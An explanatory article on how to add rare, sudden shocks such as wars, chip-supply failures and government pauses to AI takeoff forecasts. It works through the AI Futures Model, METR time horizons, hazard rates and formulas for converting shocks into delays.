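# Adding rare, sudden shocks to AI takeoff forecasts

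## What a takeoff forecast computes and what a shock would change

AI takeoff is the period when AI systems go from helping with AI research to doing all of it, and then develop abilities well beyond those of any human expert. A takeoff forecast estimates when that period begins and how long it lasts. Forecasters usually pick a few milestones, or defined levels of capability, such as the full automation of coding. They then build a model that estimates the date of each milestone from growth in computing power and research effort.

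Most takeoff models follow smooth growth curves. A war, a failure of chip supply, a financial crisis or a government-imposed pause could disrupt that growth, but such events are so rare that a model fitted to a few years of trends won't reflect them. Here, a shock means a sudden event outside the model's ordinary course that changes the level or growth of an input to AI progress. Economists who study disasters, analysts who price the risk of market crashes and climate economists have all had to add such events to smooth models. Whether their methods carry over to AI depends on what a takeoff model computes.

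### From inputs to a path of capability

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, follows a leading AI company as it automates its own research. Its main inputs are human research labour and compute, the computing power used to train models and run experiments. Both contribute to effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its physical computing power while its researchers halve the computation needed for a given result has four times as much effective compute. Capability rises with effective compute, and each milestone corresponds to a certain level of it.

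The model also contains a feedback loop. As AI becomes more capable, it does more of the research, so algorithms improve faster and effective compute grows faster. The loop is held back because good ideas get harder to find and because a project with plenty of automated researchers can still run short of compute for their experiments.

The group divides the path into three stages:

- Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff.
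- Stage 2 automates "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the top human researcher and which makes human AI researchers obsolete.
- Stage 3 covers AI improving itself without human researchers. One milestone here is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

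In some simulations the third stage takes months. In others the acceleration fades and reaching superintelligence requires more compute, so those runs are especially sensitive to interruptions in the chip supply.

Forecasters can't observe how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so they have to infer it from trends. The first version of the model used the coding time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers), and combined all three in a weighted mixture.

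A simplified version of the uplift method calculates an arrival date, the date at which AI reaches a milestone, from a few parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put current uplift at 2x and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x, with "uplift minus one" doubling every 5 months. That quantity must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, it takes 15 months. With the original doubling time but a starting uplift of only 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it takes about 44 months.

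### A wide spread of smooth curves

Changing the parameters and recomputing the date, as in that example, is a small version of Monte Carlo simulation. The full model draws a value for each uncertain parameter, computes the path those values imply, records when the path crosses each milestone, and repeats the process with a fresh draw. The spread of dates reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about the parameters. Nothing is random after the draw, and each run is a smooth curve. This curve is the base path, the trajectory a takeoff model produces when no shock occurs.

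Another recent model works the same way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asked whether better AI software could sustain an accelerating loop with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. It did so in 49% of draws. The outcome varies only because the parameters differ between draws, since nothing random happens within a run. Knowing one parameter, the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The software never sustained the loop in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

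A forecaster worried about a two-year stall could mimic it by allowing slower growth rates, and might even get the 90th percentile right. The individual runs would still be wrong, because a slow run is slow from its first day, whereas a stalled run looks normal, stops, and then recovers. As data come in, a forecaster using a smooth model would treat a bad year as evidence of a permanently lower growth rate, while one using a model with shocks could also attribute it to a temporary stall.

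### The dates as of late 2026

These forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is dated 10 November 2026 and responds to a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their model runs from August had put the chance of such a pace by November below 4%, even with the most aggressive author's parameters. They therefore kept only the runs that matched the new figure, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027.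 Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, in both cases assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Some readers thought this went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, welcomed the direction of the update but put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, named growth in experimental compute as a likely driver of the acceleration. If that is right, part of the surprise came from an input and is weaker evidence of how far AI has automated research. Forecasters can fit a smooth model to a surprise by revising its parameters or equations, but the model cannot represent a temporary burst. Shocks can speed up progress, so leaving them out can distort the early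 tail of a forecast as well as the late one.

### Arrival date and takeoff duration

Forecasters estimate takeoff duration, the time between two milestones such as the Automated Coder and superintelligence, separately from the date of the first milestone. In December 2025, Eli Lifland made his arrival dates later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown modelling errors and shortages of data. But he made his takeoff faster, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, compared with the model's 26%, and a 60% chance within three years, compared with 43%.

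In the August update, Brendan Halstead capped the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI in each run at a limit drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and infinity. In a quarter of runs, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for unknown bottlenecks. These edits add some randomness to the length of individual runs, but they don't simulate any event.

Much of Tadepalli's disagreement with the November forecast is about how long it would take to get from automated AI research to TED-AI. He points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while the step to TED-AI may depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields. Two people could therefore agree on the year the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives and still disagree widely about when TED-AI does.

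Shocks make it more important to separate the Automated Coder's arrival date from the length of the takeoff. A chip shortage that begins before the Automated Coder exists can postpone its arrival, but one that begins a month after it arrives can only lengthen the takeoff.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

How much harm a shock does also depends on the shape of the curve it interrupts. Let A be the quantity that grows, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms. Growth is exponential when the rate of change is proportional to A:

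dA/dt = kA

Every doubling then takes the same time. Growth is hyperbolic when the rate of change rises more than proportionally:

dA/dt = kA^r, with r > 1

Each doubling is now faster than the one before. If r = 2, each takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only twice as long as the first. Under the formula, A therefore reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how AI research might produce an exponent above 1. A standard equation in growth economics has ideas growing at the rate δL^λA^(1−β). Here L is research labour and δ its productivity, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour equals compute C times algorithmic efficiency A, and the equation becomes:

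dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

This is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. Ord does not expect any real process to reach infinity, and shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. True hyperbolic growth also requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, which is hard to achieve if each trip includes training a new model. The August version of the AI Futures Model partly accounts for this by simulating the training needed to put software improvements to use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

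Compute is a multiplier in Ord's equation, and many shocks would act through it. Suppose a disaster destroys half the chips and λ is 0.5, an illustrative value. Algorithmic progress immediately slows to 71% of its former speed. Effective compute also halves, since physical compute is one of its two factors. If growth then resumes at its old rate, the disaster is a level shock, a one-time loss of part of the stock. An interruption is a period in which growth itself slows or stops, as it might under an export ban or a pause. Either can delay a milestone, but the length of the delay requires a separate calculation and differs between exponential and hyperbolic paths.

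### An illustrative forecast

Real forecasts have dozens of components and go out of date within months, so a made-up one is more useful for comparing methods. In this example, the waiting time from today to some milestone has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 4 years, the 10th percentile 1.6 years and the 90th percentile 10 years. Effective compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of 1.386 in its natural logarithm. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not anyone's actual forecast, and the 4-year median is not meant as a judgment on the November dates above.

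Effective compute grows fourfold a year in every run, and arrival dates vary because it is uncertain how much effective compute the milestone requires. The median run reaches the milestone after four years, which means it requires a 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256-fold increase. A run that arrives after 1.6 years requires about a 9-fold increase, and one that arrives after 10 years requires about a million-fold increase.

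The 10th and 90th percentiles are each a factor of 2.5 from the median, but the 90th is much further away in years, which raises the mean to about 5.2 years. Published forecasts are also skewed late, often much more strongly. Lifland's December 2025 distribution had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The AI Futures Project attributes the long late tail partly to its expectation that compute and human labour will grow more slowly in later years.

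### Counting rare events

The simplest way to give this forecast some shocks is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. To find the chance of getting through T years without an event, divide the period into many short slices, each with a tiny chance of trouble, and multiply together the chances that each slice passes quietly. As the slices get shorter the product approaches e^(−hT). At 5% a year, the chance of at least one event in 4 years is therefore:

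1 − e^(−0.05 × 4) = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

Two or more events in that time have a chance of less than 2%. (Treating the 5% as a fixed probability for each calendar year gives 18.5%, a difference that hardly matters next to the uncertainty in the 5% itself.)

The 4 years in this calculation are the exposure, the time during which a shock could still delay the milestone. Exposure varies from run to run. At the same hazard rate, a run that would reach the milestone in 1.6 years has an 8% chance of being hit by a shock before then, and a run that would take 10 years has a 39% chance. Harmful shocks therefore hit runs that were already going to be late more often, and push the late tail out further than the early one.

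A full shock model, the part of a forecast that generates shocks and turns them into delays, must include both the number of events and the severity of each, expressed as a proportional loss or a length of interruption. A Poisson process does not specify severity. It also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful here because a war can cause a financial crisis and a chip shortage within weeks.

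## Finding out which disruptions a forecast already includes

Before adding shocks to a published forecast, a modeller needs to know which ones it already includes. If a forecaster has added two years to a date to allow for a war over Taiwan, and the modeller then simulates the same war, the resulting date is too late. The reverse mistake is treating a date that assumes no wars as if it already allowed for them. Some forecasters assume no disruptions, some adjust the final date by judgement, and some multiply the probability they forecast by the chance of avoiding disaster. Past disruptions also affect the trend that a forecaster extrapolates, though forecasters usually don't mention this.

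### Forecasts that assume disruption away

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question concerned high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047. AI Impacts (2022), the research group behind the survey, gave the same instruction in its questionnaire a year earlier, so a change in that instruction doesn't explain why the 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047.

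At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of 24 years without a shock is e^(−1.2), or about 30%, so the assumption excludes about 70% of the probability. The assumption is also vague, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a disruption. A pandemic that closed universities would clearly disrupt science, but a treaty that capped AI training while other research carried on might not. The instruction rules out only negative disruption, so respondents could still allow for a lucky breakthrough or a crash programme.

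A second question in the survey omitted the instruction and asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. The median answer was 2116, but the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is not an estimate of how much disruption would delay automation. Respondents to the second question first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have changed how they thought about the problem, and Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Phrasing alone had large effects elsewhere in the survey. The median for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

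People often leave out conditions like this when they quote the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the 2047 date in its summary without the assumption of undisrupted science. It also describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

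In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began basing its forecasts on the assumption that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it, for example. Before that, its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Its April and August dates may therefore be forecasts of slightly different things. The new assumption clearly excludes a government-imposed pause. Whether it also excludes a war that destroys chip factories is less clear, because such a war would slow the fastest technically feasible pace itself.

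A forecast can also leave out disruptions without stating that it assumes none. In an interview with Filan (2026) for episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland described how this can happen in scenarios such as AI 2027. If some drastic event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event over four years is 77%. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few of these events, but noted that critics could point to each one included as improbable.

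A forecast that explicitly assumes no shocks is helpful to someone building a shock model, because the base path should exclude them. Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional forecasting for the sake of policymakers, who need to know how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

The condition that no shock occurs can be read in two ways. Suppose a modeller adds shocks at 5% a year to the illustrative forecast, which has a 4-year median. Imagining that no shock ever occurs leaves the median at 4 years. Keeping only the runs that happen to escape a shock gives a median of about 3.6 years, because faster runs have less time in which a shock could hit. Only the 4-year figure describes the base path, so a modeller who added shocks to the 3.6-year figure would start from a median that is too early.

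### Adjustments by judgement

Other forecasters run a model and then adjust its result to account for what it leaves out. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast for AI 2027, describes an example in a 2025 post, *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. FutureSearch was forecasting the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research far faster than a company's best engineer and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. The company's model gave a median of January 2032, which its forecasters moved to November 2033. Schwarz calls the shift about a year, but the two dates are 22 months apart.

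He gave three main reasons:

- Governments might intervene more, or there might be a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.
- Leading AI companies might stumble. His example was OpenAI losing a lawsuit over its for-profit arm.
- The companies might not give superhuman coders full priority.

An invasion or a sudden ban is a shock, but a company's choice of priorities steadily slows progress and belongs in the base path. Schwarz did not divide the 22 months among the reasons, so nobody can subtract only the part due to Taiwan. Rare shocks probably account for only some of the 22 months, since at a 5% chance per year, fewer than three in ten runs that would otherwise last until January 2032 would include one. A modeller who wants to simulate an invasion should start from January 2032 and decide separately how much to allow for the companies' priorities.

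A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the median from 2032 to 2031. By then, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Yet the update questions whether government friction of this kind slows development very much. This matters for a shock model because a forecaster can be right that an event is likely and still overestimate its severity. It is hard to tell whether the new date of 2031 includes disruption, because accounts of the 2032 date conflict. In 2025, it was the model's own output, before any adjustment for government action, but the 2026 update lists government intervention among the reasons for the original forecast.

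Lifland's December 2025 adjustment was mainly for modelling errors and data shortages, so it has little to do with shocks. It moved his median for the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He justified it by arguing that an earlier adjustment had worked. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had preferred 2030 and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. The group had since found faults in that model, including a bug and a failure to account for diminishing returns to software research. Those faults would have made its dates wrong even without any shocks. A modeller can therefore add wars and chip-supply failures to Lifland's mid-2032 date with little risk of counting them twice.

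Vaguer adjustments are harder to handle. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median in the same forecast but widened both tails, leaving a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything, still won't exist in 2050. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident that the Automated Coder would arrive soon, partly because of "unknown unknowns". He cut the probability that it would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His change roughly doubles the chance that it arrives after 2034, and a shock model would also raise that chance. If some of the unknown unknowns are accidents and wars, combining his adjustment with a shock model would count them twice. It is safer to add shocks to the model's raw output, then ask whether the remaining reasons still justify an adjustment.

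### Multiplying the chances of survival

A third approach gives disruption explicit probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. Their numbers are now of interest mainly for the method. They multiplied the probabilities of five technical steps, such as inventing the algorithms and scaling up chip production, and got about 1%. They then multiplied this by the chances of avoiding five kinds of "derailment":

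| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | Fears about jobs and national security would push governments to act |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | Very capable but expensive AI might itself advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, and a rival might attack a country that developed AGI |
| Pandemic | 90% | Engineered pandemics would become more likely, and natural ones less |
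| Severe depression | 95% | One depression every 200 years, with a 50% chance that it delays the milestone past 2043 |

The chance of avoiding all five is:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

This leaves a 62% chance of derailment and brings the whole forecast down to 0.4%. The depression estimate is the closest of the five to a shock model, because it separates how often depressions happen from the chance that one does enough damage to cause derailment.

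Critics argued that if the technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, then in the rare worlds where they do succeed, they probably succeed just before the deadline, leaving little time for anything to go wrong. A 62% chance of derailment over 20 years is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of 4.9% a year, and at that rate the chance of derailment in the last two years would be only 9%.

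The two forecasters answered that derailments happen before the milestone, not after it. On their reading, the technical probabilities assume no derailments, and the 62% applies to worlds that would otherwise be on track. Those worlds are then exposed to derailment for the full 20 years, and the multiplication is valid. A world that would only just make the deadline is also easy to derail, since even a short interruption pushes it past 2043.

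But this answer fits badly with some of the reasons in the table. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely once AGI exists, so the higher risk can't apply to earlier years. They replied that expensive, uneven AGI would arrive well before AI cheap enough to meet their definition. That is plausible, but it means the hazard rate rises partway through the 20 years, and a single probability for the whole period doesn't show when.

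Critics also pointed out that the derailments overlap with the technical steps. Heavy regulation would slow work on algorithms and chips, so a world in which that work succeeds is less likely to have heavy regulation. Similarly, a world that has massively expanded chip production probably depends less on Taiwan. The two forecasters conceded that their estimate for Taiwan might be too closely tied to where factories are today. Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct only if each is conditional on the others, which is very hard to estimate by intuition.

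The list also contains only bad events. One critic added three good ones that might put a late project back on track: an international race, scientific breakthroughs from AGI that was still too expensive for general use, and an economic boom. Giving each a 5% chance raised the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each 1% would raise it to about 3%. The two forecasters accepted that including such events was reasonable. The effect is so large because they thought 99% of worlds were already off track. In a forecast with a median of 4 years, far fewer worlds would miss a deadline 20 years away, so good shocks would change the probability of meeting it much less, but leaving them out would still bias the early tail.

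A probability of derailment applies only to a fixed deadline. If the question is whether a milestone arrives by 2043, a two-year interruption derails a project due in 2042 but not one due in 2030. To produce a full distribution of dates, a modeller needs the length of each delay.

### Disruptions hidden in the trend

Suppose a forecaster fits a growth rate to data from 2010 to 2026. Those years include the COVID-19 pandemic, a global chip shortage and American controls on chip exports to China. The fitted rate already includes any effect these events had on the series. If the forecaster extrapolates that rate and then simulates pandemics and chip shortages at their historical frequency, they count those effects twice.

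A made-up example shows the size of the error. Suppose effective compute grew fourfold a year on average over those 16 years, but disruptions cost a total of one year's growth. The undisturbed growth rate was then 16/15 of the fitted one in logarithms:

1.386 × 16/15 ≈ 1.479, or about 4.4-fold a year

The median run in the illustrative forecast needs a 256-fold increase. This takes 3.75 years at the undisturbed rate, or 4 years on average with disruptions at the historical rate. If the forecaster instead keeps the fourfold rate and adds the same disruptions again, the run takes 4.27 years. This double counting adds about three months, which is small compared with the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

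A modeller can avoid counting disruptions twice by raising the growth rate from fourfold to 4.4-fold and simulating every disruption, or by keeping the fourfold rate and simulating only disruption beyond the historical average. The first method gives a more realistic spread of dates because some runs avoid disruption and others lose a year or more, while the second builds the same small average delay into every run.

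The date of a disruption also affects how much of it a forecast includes. If the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute by least squares, a lasting loss in the middle of the period lowers the slope 1.5 times as much as it lowers the average growth rate between the first and last points. A loss one year before the end lowers the slope only about a third as much as it lowers that average. The slope may therefore reflect most of the pandemic's effect but very little of the effect of a disruption in 2025.

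Very rare events usually aren't in the trend. An event that happens once in 50 years on average has a 73% chance of not happening in a given 16-year period. The years from 2010 to 2026 had a pandemic, but no war over Taiwan and no enforced halt to AI development. Leaving out events like these is a bigger danger than counting them twice.

This is especially true of recent AI forecasts, because many use very short trends. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of how long METR's coding time horizon takes to double, partly because new models had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. A trend that starts in 2024 excludes the pandemic's acute phase. The group's newer estimate from coding uplift uses surveys of Anthropic staff taken only seven months apart. If shocks have a 5% chance of occurring each year, the chance of one occurring in seven months is about 3%.

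Short trends can contain good luck instead. In those surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x, so "uplift minus one" doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. It can take a long time to tell a temporary burst from a new growth rate. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the faster progress since 2024 was temporary, because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and he expected them to run out of room to keep scaling it that fast. Four months later the fast trend had continued, and he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

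A trend also reflects an obstacle only at its past strength. Halstead considered whether AI systems' poor judgement and imperfect alignment with their users' aims might delay the Automated Coder. He thought the uplift trend should already reflect these weaknesses, since they have been limiting uplift so far. But if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, they could become the bottleneck and bend the trend downwards. Similarly, a fitted growth rate may include the effect of existing export controls, but not the effect of suddenly tightening or repealing them.

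A forecast can also include disruptions that don't come from a fitted trend. The AI Futures Model has inputs growing more slowly in later years, partly because of limits on chip production, investment and energy. Adding a gradual chip shortage would repeat part of that projection, but adding the sudden loss of a major factory would not. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far, yet the group runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond. It acknowledges that reality is more likely to diverge dramatically from the model the further it extrapolates, and the model's smooth curves do not include that growing risk.

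### A checklist for reading a forecast

Anyone adding shocks to an existing forecast can start with three questions:

1. What does it assume away? Conditions may be in the wording of a survey question, the definition of a milestone or an appendix. It helps to test them against specific events, such as a pandemic, a war over Taiwan, a chip-export ban and a voluntary pause, because a phrase like "no major disruption" may cover some and not others.
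2. What does the fitted trend contain? The answer depends on the first and last years of the data, on what happened between them, and on any slowdown the forecaster has built into future inputs. Favourable surprises count as well as harmful ones.
3. What did the forecaster add by hand? The model's output and the adjusted date should be separate, with a reason for each change. If only the adjusted date is available, running the shock model with and without the suspected duplicates shows how much the uncertainty matters.

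The illustrative forecast is defined so that its percentiles are conditional on no shock of any kind, fourfold growth is the undisturbed rate, and nothing is adjusted by hand. Every shock can therefore be added in full.

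## Turning a shock into a delay

A shock model generates events such as a fire that destroys 30% of the chips or a treaty that halves the pace of training for two years. A forecast is a distribution of dates, so every shock model needs a rule for converting these events into lost time. The rule is simple when growth is exponential and only slightly harder when the growth rate itself rises. Converting a shock that hits compute alone is difficult because nobody knows how well research labour can replace compute.

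### Losses and slowdowns under exponential growth

Suppose effective compute grows at rate g, measured in natural logarithms, and a disaster destroys a fraction b of it. What remains must grow back to the old level, which takes a time t such that (1 − b)e^(gt) = 1. Solving for t gives the delay:

delay = −ln(1 − b)/g

In the illustrative forecast, g is 1.386 a year, so a 30% loss causes a delay of 0.357/1.386 = 0.26 years, or about 3 months. If effective compute only doubled each year, the same loss would cause a delay of 6 months. The delay is the same whether the disaster happens with one year left in the run or ten.

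For an interruption, let growth run at a fraction s of its normal speed for D years. The stock then misses out on gD(1 − s) of logarithmic growth, and making that up at the normal rate takes:

delay = D(1 − s)

Two years of growth at half speed cause a one-year delay, and a six-month halt causes a six-month delay, whatever the normal growth rate. If chips wear out and nobody can replace them, the stock shrinks, s is negative, and the delay is longer than the interruption. Delays from lost compute and from slower growth add together, so a war that destroys 30% of effective compute and then halves its growth for two years causes a delay of about 15 months.

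The interruption formula assumes that normal growth returns before the milestone arrives. But a run with R years of normal growth left might reach the milestone while progress is still slow. It would take R/s years rather than R, so the delay is R(1 − s)/s. For example, if six months of normal growth are left, a two-year spell at half speed delays the milestone by six months, rather than the year given by the interruption formula. A shock model should use the smaller of the two results. For a permanent slowdown, only R(1 − s)/s applies, and distant milestones are delayed the most.

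### When growth accelerates

Hyperbolic growth follows dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1. It is convenient here to write φ for r − 1, so that a higher φ means stronger acceleration. Ord finds the time between two levels of A by adding up the time that each small gain takes. The same sum, carried on to infinity, gives the time left before the formula breaks down:

R = A^(−φ)/(φk)

A loss replaces A with (1 − b)A, which multiplies the remaining time by (1 − b)^(−φ). The delay is therefore:

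delay = R[(1 − b)^(−φ) − 1]

With φ = 0.5 and b = 30%, the bracketed term is 0.195. The loss then causes a delay of about 9 months if R is 4 years and about 2 months if R is 1 year. A real milestone lies at a finite level, but the shock delays it by the same amount, because getting from the milestone to infinity takes equally long with or without the shock. R must still be the time to infinity, which is somewhat longer than the time to the milestone.

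The same percentage loss causes a shorter delay late in the process because A has grown by that amount more recently. A 30% loss returns A to an earlier level, and the delay is the time since A passed that level. With 4 years left, the logarithm of A grows by about 0.5 a year, so the delay is 9 months. With 1 year left, it grows four times as fast, and the delay is 2 months.

| Share of stock lost | Exponential, fourfold a year | Hyperbolic, φ = 0.5, 4 years left | Hyperbolic, φ = 0.5, 1 year left |
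|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 30% | 3 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 20 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 20 months | 8.6 years | 26 months |

The delays in the third column are long mostly because growth is slow at that point, not because it is accelerating. When the hyperbolic path has 1.44 years left, it is growing at exactly the fourfold rate, and a 30% loss delays it by 3.4 months, compared with 3.1 months on the exponential path. The hyperbolic delay is slightly longer because growth on that path resumes at a slower rate after the loss.

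An interruption that slows every part of the process by the same factor still causes a delay of D(1 − s) on an accelerating path. With three months left, destroying 30% of the stock delays progress by less than three weeks, while a six-month halt delays it by six months. Late in a takeoff, a pause therefore matters much more than a disaster that destroys equipment but lets work continue.

Wars and fires also destroy chips but leave algorithms intact. In Ord's equation for research done entirely by AI, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to C^λ, where C is physical compute. If a shock permanently destroys a fraction b of the chips and compute is otherwise constant, each further gain in algorithmic efficiency takes (1 − b)^(−λ) times as long. With λ at 0.5, losing 30% of the chips makes the remaining time about 20% longer, so this delay is also shorter when the shock comes later.

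### How METR measures time horizons

To apply these formulas to real AI systems, a forecaster needs to know how compute affects some measure of capability. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt timed software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

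The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The contractors also know little about the project behind a task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A loss of compute that sets progress back by one doubling could cause a short delay in one part of the range and a longer one in another.

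### What a compute slowdown does to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if companies could not keep increasing their compute at the usual pace. Their model has two equations. In one, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function. The other is the standard equation for the growth of ideas, but with E, the compute used for experiments, as the only research input:

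dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles down, because faster algorithmic growth raises A^β and pulls the ratio back. Algorithms then grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow in step with each other, the result is:

growth of Y = ε(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

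Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires ε to be constant too. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so s in the interruption formula has the same value for capability as for compute.

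The equations also imply that a lasting loss of chips adds a further delay, because a company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and its algorithms gradually fall behind where they would have been. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. If effective compute grows fourfold a year and the company never replaces the 30% of its chips that it lost, the delay eventually rises from 3 months, which counts only the lost stock, to 3 × (1 + 0.95), or about 6 months.

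To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share the same algorithms, so a constant ε predicts that plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute will give straight lines with the same slope in both families. Fitting a single slope gave a within-group R² of 0.906. The line flattened at the top, possibly because the Llama models all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size, so some used their compute less efficiently than others. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, R² rose to 0.949.

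The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families, Llama and Qwen. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks. The largest of these models were roughly comparable to GPT-4, whose time horizon is about 4 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that take days or weeks.

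Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that the growth rate for 2029–30 would continue afterwards. On this projection, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them with 80% reliability arrives 7 years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because the stricter milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it happens at the slower rate.

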